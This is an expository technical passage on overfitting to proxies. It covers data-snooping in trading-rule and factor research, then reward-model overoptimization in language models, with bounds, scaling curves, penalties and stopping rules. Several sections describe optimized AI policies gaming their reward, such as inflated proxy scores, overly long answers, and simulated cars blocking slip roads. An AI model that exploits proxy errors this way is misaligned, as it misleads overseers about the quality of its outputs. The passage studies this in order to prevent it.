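*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) applied the reality check to 7,846 rules that trade on past prices and volumes. An earlier study had found that 26 such rules all beat holding cash on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. But investors had been trying rules for a century and forgetting the failures, so the 26 could have been the survivors of a much larger, unrecorded search. The paper used the 7,846 rules to try to reconstruct that search.

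| Period | Best rule's return per year | p-value, tested alone | p-value, reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The results from before 1987 remained significant after the correction. For the later periods, a researcher who reported only the best rule would have claimed a discovery that a search of this size could easily have produced by luck. The early profits also didn't depend entirely on hindsight, since a trader who switched every day to the rule with the best record so far would have earned 14.9% a year over the whole century, before trading costs.

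*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared backtests of 888 strategies, built by users of the online trading platform Quantopian, with at least six months of later performance. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later ones, and strategies whose creators had run more backtests fell further short of their backtests. The first figure is low partly because the follow-up was short. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, five-year backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation over the next six months even if nobody had overfitted. The link between the number of backtests and the shortfall is better evidence of overfitting.

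Academic economists have done a similar search for *factors*, characteristics of companies that predict their share returns, such as a low price relative to the company's accounting value. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) counted hundreds of published factors and argued that most of the claimed findings are probably false. They recommend requiring a t-statistic of at least 3 for a new factor, meaning that the average return is at least three standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2. Out of 1,000 worthless factors, about 46 would have a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction, and about 3 would have one beyond 3.

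Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined 153 factors with a statistical model that uses evidence about each factor to help estimate related ones, and found that about 82% replicated. The factors also generally worked in data from 93 countries, most of which the original researchers had not searched. This would be hard to explain if the factors were mostly noise. The 153 factors fall into only 13 themes, so hundreds of published factors may represent far fewer independent ideas. Part of the disagreement is about how to correct for unpublished failures, because researchers have to guess how many there were.

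A factor can replicate and still earn less than its discoverers reported. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of share returns. Average returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. If the predictors had been pure noise, returns would have fallen by about 100% as soon as the sample ended.

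### Why selection costs more than in machine learning

Competition removes obvious opportunities in finance, so the remaining signal is weak. On ImageNet, the best network that Recht and colleagues tested beat AlexNet by 26 percentage points, while the standard error of an accuracy score on 10,000 images is at most half a point. In finance, a worthwhile improvement in the Sharpe ratio may be no larger than the standard error. If one strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 is backtested alongside 44 worthless ones over five years, it has the best result only about half the time.

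Finance researchers cannot collect more history for a period such as the 1990s, whereas machine-learning researchers can collect more photographs. An investor who receives an impressive backtest also rarely learns how many others the researcher discarded, whereas Kaggle knows how many submissions each entrant has made. Bailey and colleagues compare this to a fraud in which a manager sends a market forecast to many people, predicting a rise to half and a fall to the rest, and then repeats this with only those who received the correct forecast. If the manager starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will receive ten correct forecasts in a row.

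Backtests that use language models can also suffer from contamination, because a model may have read about the events it is supposed to predict. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact values of economic variables from before their training cutoff, and that telling them to ignore later information did not reliably prevent this. Testing only on data from after the cutoff avoids contamination, but it takes four years to bring the standard error of the Sharpe ratio down to 0.5, and by then the model will probably be obsolete.

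### Three causes of decay

A strategy can do worse than its backtest because the researcher selected it partly for lucky results, because the market changed, or because other traders began to exploit the same pattern. Stricter testing helps only with the first problem, since even a real pattern can later disappear.

Selection on noise should lower returns as soon as the original sample ends, whether or not anyone publishes the strategy. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% fall as an upper limit on its effect, since part of the fall may have come from traders who learned of a pattern before publication or from changes in the market. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications. The timing supports this, but it can't completely rule out other market changes over the same years.

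Bailey and colleagues argue that when a seasonal trading rule stops working, there was often no real effect to begin with, although people usually explain the failure by saying that other traders discovered the effect and traded it away.

Of the 7,846 trading rules tested on the Dow, a five-day moving average performed best over both the first 90 years, with an average return of 18.7% a year, and the full century, with 17.2%. These averages imply a return of only about 3% a year from 1987 to 1996. If the rule's returns varied by about 16% a year, the standard error of a ten-year average is 5 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly 16. Selection is also unlikely to explain it, because the best of 7,846 worthless rules would be expected to earn only about 6% a year over 90 years. The pattern was probably real and then faded, but it is impossible to tell from the returns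 alone whether traders removed it or the market changed for other reasons.

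## Why a proxy that is accurate on average fails when optimized

Optimization can make a reward model fail by moving the policy towards outputs that were rare when developers tested the reward model. This can happen even when nothing in the world changes, unlike when a trading rule stops working because the market has changed.

The usual test of a reward model uses held-out pairs of outputs from a reference policy. People choose the better output in each pair, and the reward model's *accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it scores that output higher. Accuracy is therefore an average over the outputs the reference policy usually produces.

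Suppose the quality of ordinary outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model scores them all correctly. Its only mistake is to give the highest scores of all to one kind of bad output, which has a quality of −3 and makes up one in 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs. Only 0.2% of random pairs include a bad output, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-n sampling against it gives these results:

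| n | Chance of returning a bad output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.0 |

A test on 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of containing no bad output. A much larger test would contain some, but the measured accuracy would still be about 99.8%.

### The error after optimization

As before, π₀ is the reference policy, π is the optimized policy and ξ(y) is the proxy's error on output y. The ratio w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) is how many times more likely optimization has made that output. An average under π can then be rewritten as a weighted average under π₀, which mathematicians call a *change of measure*:

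average of |ξ| under π = average of w|ξ| under π₀

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The average of w² under π₀ equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (w − 1)² under π₀. Therefore

mean absolute error after optimization ≤ root-mean-square error under π₀ × √(1 + χ²)

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) uses this inequality to study how language models overoptimize. The inequality requires only that the mean squared error be finite and that π₀ can produce every output π can, whereas the KL bound requires light tails.

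For best-of-n with no ties, w is nu^(n−1), where u is the share of outputs that score lower. The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

Mroueh shows that this is still an upper limit under weaker conditions that allow ties. The error multiplier, √(1 + χ²), is n/√(2n − 1), or roughly √(n/2) when n is large:

| n | χ² | Largest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
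| 16 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 22.4 |
| 60,000 | 30,000 | 173 |

The error reaches this limit only if its size is proportional to w, which means that nearly all of it is in roughly the top 1/n of outputs by proxy score. Suppose a proxy is exact except on 0.1% of outputs, which it overrates by 3.16 points and ranks above all the others. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1, so the limit for best-of-1,000 is 2.24. Best-of-1,000 returns one of these overrated outputs 63% of the time, so the actual mean error is 2.0. If the proxy had *underrated* the same outputs by 3.16 points and ranked them last, the root-mean-square error would be the same, but best-of-1,000 would almost never return one.

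Most errors are less damaging. If the scores are pure normal noise with standard deviation σ, best-of-1,000 selects an average error of 3.24σ, far below the limit of 22.4σ. But a developer can't easily tell which case applies. A sample of 500 judged outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of the overrated ones, and the developer would then estimate the error as zero.

### A gold reward model in place of people

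Researchers had often seen language models get worse under heavy optimization, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully, using their gold reward model in place of human judges. They sampled pairs of answers from a policy and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

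Their paper shows what best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

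Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but drawing more replaced it with worse answers. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole higher than the sponge.

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set that policy's average gold score to zero. The fitted curves are

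best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves fell later and more gently. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at 2.7 times the distance of its peak, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

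Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a fit to existing data, although d grew by only 30% over that range. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

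The measured fall was much slower than in the worst case. Each doubling of n multiplies the worst-case error by about 1.4, while in the fitted curve it adds a fixed loss of about 0.69β, which the α term partly offsets. So the proxies' errors were not all concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

Mroueh's explanation for the fall doesn't quite fit these results. It gives an upper limit for reinforcement learning with the same shape as the best-of-n curve, a multiple of d minus a multiple of d². Gao and colleagues tried a more general formula, d(α − βd^γ), which has that shape when γ is 1, but the best fits had a small γ. If that slower decline continues at large distances, the proxies' overestimation must grow more slowly than Mroueh assumes.

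Reinforcement learning gained less per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n, and it needed far more divergence before it lowered the gold score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. On that plot, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but reached a higher peak gold score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leaves the region where the proxy was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length without limit. The paper reports that policies had written very long answers when a short one would have been better. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it from other causes, such as heavy-tailed noise.

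### Tests against other goals

A gold reward model is itself a proxy for human judgement. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also used a large reward model as the goal and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimizing for the smaller model's reward without restraint lowered the average true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train a policy directly on the larger model for comparison, because they found that enough optimization could exploit the larger model too.

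Huang, Block and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions whose answers a program can check. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, they sampled 8,192 answers per question from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With the weakest reward model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. With three larger reward models, it was 4%, 12% and 13% higher. The first result confirms that optimizing a proxy can reduce performance on a goal that is not itself a reward model. The other results show that 8,192 samples are not enough to make every proxy do net harm.

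### A different failure from overfitting

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that overoptimization is distinct from overfitting because it involves a counterfactual question. The training data contain judgements of the reference policy's outputs, but optimizing the policy requires predicting how people would judge outputs that are missing from the data. A new test set from the reference policy would reveal ordinary overfitting in the reward model but could easily miss this problem.

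They point out that collecting fresh judgements during training reduces overoptimization, which supports their view. New judgements of the current policy's outputs show where the proxy is wrong now. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that if a developer splits reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold score would rise by βd ln k, or about 1.4βd for four stages. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

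Limited data still contributes to both failures. A reward model with unlimited data on every possible output would have no errors to exploit, except where the judgements themselves were wrong. In overoptimization, though, the search also determines which errors matter.

### Coverage

If the reference policy rarely produces good outputs, low average error says little about how the proxy treats them. Theorists measure this with *coverage*. For a target policy π*, the coverage coefficient is

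C = average of π*(y)/π₀(y) under π*

C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from π₀, so a large value means that π₀ covers π* poorly. If 1% of the reference policy π₀'s outputs are correct and π* picks among them in proportion to their probabilities under π₀, C is 100.

Suppose 1% of outputs are correct and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. A reward model that scores every output 0 has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, but it is completely wrong about the correct outputs, and no method could use its scores to find them. Huang, Block and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any selection method, a root-mean-square error of ε and C of at least 16, there are cases in which the method falls short of some target policy with coverage at most C by at least ¼ε√C. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, as in this example, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

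They also analyse best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once n is large enough, its shortfall is at most a constant times

C ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n

More samples make it more likely that one of them is good, but also that one is badly overrated. With the best choice of n, the bound on the loss shrinks roughly as ε^(2/3), so making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate tightens the bound only about 100-fold. The paper proves that best-of-n can't do better than this in the worst case. The loss can't exceed the full range of the true reward, although the paper describes it as arbitrarily large when n grows.

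Best-of-n does much better if π* never makes any output too much more likely than π₀ does. This holds for questions with simple right or wrong answers when the reference policy gets them right reasonably often, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal for them.

### Penalties based on chi-squared

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the proxy score. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its proxy score. Huang, Block and colleagues replace KL with half the chi-squared divergence, and the best policy then has

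w(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β, or 0 if this is negative

where λ is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose ordinary outputs score 0.5, one output in 1,000 is bad but scores 1, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. The policy returns a bad output 13% of the time with the KL penalty and 0.6% of the time with the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty would also limit a rare output whose high score was accurate.

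The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm draws candidates from the reference policy and accepts them with probabilities proportional to w(y). It achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and its performance never falls below a fixed floor, however many samples it draws. But choosing the best β requires knowing the coverage and the reward model's error. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, the algorithm's accuracy was 0.9% above the reference policy's, while best-of-n's was 5.6% below it. With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because it used the best β for each task while best-of-n always used 8,192 samples.

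The 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues applies the same idea to training by changing one line of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With this change, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, rather than how well they cover the worst-covered policy in the class. The guarantee assumes that true rewards are bounded and that preferences follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards. The paper proves that no method can offer the same guarantee for all preferences, including circular ones.

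Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation between proxy and goal. Rescale both so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let r now be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the goal plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz argument limits how far optimization can raise the average remainder, which gives

gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

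In the normal-noise model with three times as much variance in the goal as in the noise, r is 0.87. For best-of-n, in standard deviations:

| n | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in goal | Actual gain in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 1.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.52 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −9.2 | 2.81 |

The guarantee is strongest at about n = 8 and is gone by n = 64, although the goal keeps rising in this model. We can't use a correlation measured under the reference policy to distinguish this harmless case from one in which the goal collapses.

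For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate χ² from the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step eventually take patients far outside the healthy glucose range. This change raises a penalty based on occupancy but hardly affects one based on individual actions.

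They tested penalties in five environments and measured the true reward, which is better when higher:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
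| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short commutes. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a motorway slip road, so the two agreed well in ordinary traffic. The optimized cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but everyone behind them was stuck.

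For the language model, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, and the difference between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the spread between training runs. The evidence for occupancy penalties is stronger, especially in glucose control. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on the true reward, which a developer normally couldn't observe. Their theorem also guarantees only that the true reward has improved whenever the right-hand side is positive, not that any policy can improve on the reference.

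### Designs and molecules

Engineers have the same problem when they optimize a design against a learned model of its performance, called a *surrogate*. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks such as designing robot bodies and DNA sequences from a fixed set of past measurements. An optimizer that follows the surrogate's gradient can find designs whose predicted performance is mistakenly high. The paper's method searches for such designs during training and lowers the surrogate's predictions for them. The chi-squared bound gives no useful guarantee here, because moving all the probability to a single point in a continuous space makes the divergence infinite.

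Chemists disagree about how often this happens when they optimize molecules. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz and colleagues split a set of known compounds in two and trained a separate model of biological activity on each half. They then generated molecules that scored highly on one model and scored them again with the other. The second model's scores fell behind the first's, which they interpreted as a sign that the search was exploiting quirks of the first model.

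Langevin and colleagues (2022) replied that the two models already disagreed about known compounds before any optimization. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6, known compounds that score 3 standard deviations above average on one will typically score only about 1.8 above average on the other. With better predictive models, the generated molecules scored well on both. The reply weakens the evidence for exploitation in this case and shows why a gap between two scores after optimization is hard to interpret without knowing how large it was beforehand. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that a molecule works, however, since both may make the same mistake.

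### Does accuracy predict the result?

Reward-model benchmarks are useful only if higher accuracy leads to better policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared scores on its benchmark with results after optimization. Accuracy predicted best-of-n performance well but predicted reinforcement learning performance less reliably, because results there also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

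Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason for the difference. Accuracy and best-of-n depend only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a policy chooses between two outputs with equal probability, the gradient that trains it is proportional to the difference between their scores. A reward model that separates the outputs by 0.01 ranks them as accurately as one that separates them by 1, but it gives the policy a gradient 100 times smaller.

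"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that training can be extremely slow when a reward model gives similar scores to most of a policy's outputs, even if it ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate model with more varied scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same training time. The variation also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work poorly for another. This slow improvement is a different problem from overoptimization, in which the policy moves towards bad outputs, and measuring only the reward model's accuracy can fail to reveal either one.

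## Regularization and early stopping against a proxy

Machine-learning developers often deliberately stop short of the best possible proxy score. *Regularization* adds a penalty that pulls the solution towards a reference point, and *early stopping* ends training before the proxy reaches its optimum. Both work well against overfitting, but they require information that may be missing when the proxy is wrong.

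### Shrinking an estimate

Suppose an experimenter estimates a coefficient whose true value is b, and the estimate has a random error with variance v. Multiplying the estimate by a number g between 0 and 1 pulls it towards zero and changes its expected squared error to

(1 − g)²b² + g²v

The first term is the squared *bias*, the systematic error that shrinking introduces, and the second is the remaining variance. At g = 0.9, the variance falls by 19%, while the squared bias is only 1% of b². A small enough amount of shrinkage therefore always helps. The best g is b²/(b² + v), so noisier estimates need more shrinkage.

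*Ridge regression* shrinks many coefficients at once by minimizing the average squared error on the sample plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. If the sample's inputs have variance s along one of their principal directions, ridge multiplies the ordinary least-squares estimate in that direction by s/(s + λ). With n examples and noise of variance σ², the least-squares estimate has variance σ²/(ns), so the estimates are noisiest in the directions where s is smallest, and ridge shrinks those most.

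Gradient descent has nearly the same effect if it starts from zero and stops early. With very small steps, the distance to the least-squares estimate shrinks at a rate s in each direction, so by time t training has covered a share 1 − e^(−ts) of the way. It learns the strong directions first. Setting λ to 1/t makes the two methods similar, as in this example with 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and a true squared coefficient of 0.1 in every direction:

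| Input variance s | Share kept by ridge, λ = 0.1 | Share kept by stopping at t = 10 | Error of least squares | Error of ridge | Error of early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 100% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63% | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% | 1.000 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Total | | | 1.110 | 0.150 | 0.154 |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that stopping at time t gives coefficients whose expected squared error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio never exceeded 1.22, and the error at the best stopping time was only 0.4% higher than with the best ridge penalty. The proof covers least squares, not neural networks.

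### What each method needs

Ridge pulls coefficients towards zero, so it works well only if the true coefficients are fairly close to zero. If the squared coefficients in the table were 10 instead of 0.1, the same penalty would raise the total error from 1.1 to 10.9. The best λ is the noise variance divided by the product of n and the average squared coefficient, so choosing it requires a prior belief about the size of the coefficients.

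Stopping training at a fixed time implies a similar belief. Ali and colleagues show that the early-stopped solution is the best estimate under a particular normal prior centred on zero. In practice, developers rarely state a prior and instead stop when the loss on held-out data starts to rise.

Early stopping works only if the holdout measures the goal. In the newsletter example, the holdout instead measures agreement with the annotators, so training stops when that agreement is highest. Shrinkage won't remove the annotators' mistake either, because the mistake is a strong, consistent pattern, and ridge and early stopping preserve strong patterns. A penalty large enough to erase it would also erase much of what the filter had correctly learned.

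If nobody can measure the goal, the proxy score can't show when to stop optimizing, because it keeps improving. The stopping point then has to be based on assumptions about how far the proxy and the goal differ.

### Penalties on a policy

When developers optimize a policy, the reference point is usually the reference policy π₀. For a proxy score r and a penalty weight β, they maximize

average of r under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

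The solution, which the last section compared with its chi-squared counterpart, is an *exponentially tilted* version of the reference policy:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) under π₀. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π_β.

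In the normal-noise model, a penalty weight of 1 gives the same policy as maximizing the proxy within the earlier budget of 2 nats. Stopping an ordinary training run at 2 nats may give a different policy, with a lower proxy score.

The tilting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the score as the evidence, but it treats every score as equally reliable. Ridge regression shrinks a direction more when the data contain little information about it, whereas a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with the same score by the same factor, even if the reward model's training data contained nothing like one of them. The KL penalty also doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang found most likely to make optimization counterproductive.

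*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the damage from a wrong proxy under a KL penalty. It compares the policy trained on the proxy with the one that the same penalty would have produced from the true reward, and scores both by true reward minus the penalty:

shortfall ≤ coverage × (variance of the proxy's error) / (2β)

The developer measures the variance on a chosen distribution of outputs. Coverage is the largest factor by which the proxy-trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on a path between them makes an output more likely than that distribution does. Adding the same error to every score has no effect because it does not change the variance. A larger β lowers the bound if coverage stays the same, but it also keeps the ideal policy closer to the reference, so a small shortfall may only mean that neither policy has moved far from it.

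### Gao and colleagues' penalty runs

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths in reinforcement learning, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalties did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. They made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. For this reason, Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm also has a built-in penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point. The built-in penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization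 than the explicit one, and they don't know why.

If the result holds more widely, a KL penalty sets where optimization stops but does not make the proxy any safer at that point. The developer still has to find the right penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could do only by using the true reward.

In the gold-score curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence keeps 75% of the peak gain for best-of-n and 85% for reinforcement learning. Continuing to four times the ideal divergence keeps none of it for best-of-n and 61% for reinforcement learning. A developer who could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction should therefore stop early, at least if the proxy behaves like the ones in these experiments.

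### A stopping rule from geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point without measuring the goal. The paper studies *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward at each step, with later rewards counting for less.

In the occupancy measure, later steps count for less too. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each entry in its occupancy measure times the corresponding reward. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and a reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction of increasing expected reward. The possible policies fill a *polytope*, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and every corner is a policy that never randomizes.

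Imagine this shape as a polygon on paper, with the proxy's arrow pointing straight up. The true reward's arrow leans 30° to one side. Optimization starts inside the polygon and moves straight up, which raises both rewards. When it reaches the boundary, it has to turn and follow an edge, for example up and to the right. The proxy still rises, but the true reward may not:

| Slope of the edge | Proxy gain per unit of distance | True gain if its arrow leans left | True gain if its arrow leans right |
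|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 40° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 20° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The polygon is convex, so each edge on the way up is less steep than the one before. This is why the true reward often rises at first and falls later, and why a smaller angle between the two arrows makes a fall less likely.

Suppose the developer knows only that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some true reward within that angle would fall during a step if and only if

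(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

where the arrow includes only directions in which policies can differ. The rule is to stop before the first such step. In the example, sin 30° is 0.5, so the agent follows the first two edges and stops before the third. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the way, this choice also gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

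The paper derives a penalty from the same assumption. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case true reward is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward minus this penalty, which is the product of tan θ, the arrow's length, and the size of the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the arrow. The strength of this penalty, unlike that of a KL penalty, follows directly from a stated belief about how wrong the proxy is.

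Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They drew two random reward functions and blended them in different proportions to make proxies at various angles from the true reward. They varied the optimization pressure by changing the strength of a regularizer that favours random actions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

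The paper's introduction says this happens "with high probability", although the rate is only one case in five. The figure also depends on the mix of environments and the random rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies designed by people fail.

The stopping rule prevented every fall in these experiments, but on average it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. In most runs there was no fall to prevent, so the lost reward brought no benefit. As the table shows, the rule keeps the agent off the 20° edge because the true reward might lean left, but if it leans right, the agent misses a gain of 0.77 per unit. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do worse than unrestrained optimization and recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

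The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the developer's limit, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. An overestimate is safe but stops the agent sooner. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward or from what is known about how the proxy was learned. Estimating it would be hard for a language model's reward model, because the angle depends on outputs the reference policy rarely produces as well as common ones.

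### Softer selection

Best-of-n can also be regularized. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to e^(r/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, the pick is nearly uniform, and as n grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted policy.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a fixed number of samples limits how far best-of-n can move from the reference policy, and that this limit disappears if the number can grow. But for soft selection with scores between 0 and R, a bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) implies that the KL divergence never exceeds R/β, however many samples the developer draws.

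In the example from the last section, where one output in 1,000 is bad but scores 1 instead of 0.5, the chance of returning a bad output with β = 0.1 is:

| n | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 13% |

The example makes soft selection look better than it is, because the ordinary outputs all have the same score and choosing among them at random loses nothing. When scores carry real information about quality, soft selection discards some of it.

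Aminian and colleagues bound the *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. Let C be 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy produces a truly best output, and let C′ be the same for the output that the proxy scores highest. As n grows, the bounds approach

best-of-n: √ε_max × (√C′ + √C)

soft best-of-n: √ε_β × (√C′ + √C) + β ln C

Here ε_max is the proxy's largest squared error, and ε_β is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(squared error/β) under the reference policy. When β is large, ε_β is close to the mean squared error. Soft best-of-n has the lower bound if

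β ln C < (√ε_max − √ε_β) × (√C′ + √C)

The paper prints this condition without the square roots around the errors, which is inconsistent with its own theorems.

With C = C′ = 100, β = 0.002, and rewards between 0 and 1, if the proxy is wrong by 0.04 on one output in 1,000 and exact on the rest, the bound is 0.80 for best-of-n and 0.04 for soft best-of-n. If the proxy is wrong by 0.04 on every output, the bounds are 0.80 and 0.81, respectively. Softening therefore helps when large errors are rare, but not when they occur on every output.

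The twentyfold advantage in the first case comes mostly from a loose bound. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.04, the output with the highest proxy score can be at most 0.08 worse than the best one, by the same argument that limited the damage from a misspecified loss to 2Δ. The fair comparison is therefore 0.04 against 0.08. Both numbers are upper limits, so soft selection need not do better in a particular case.

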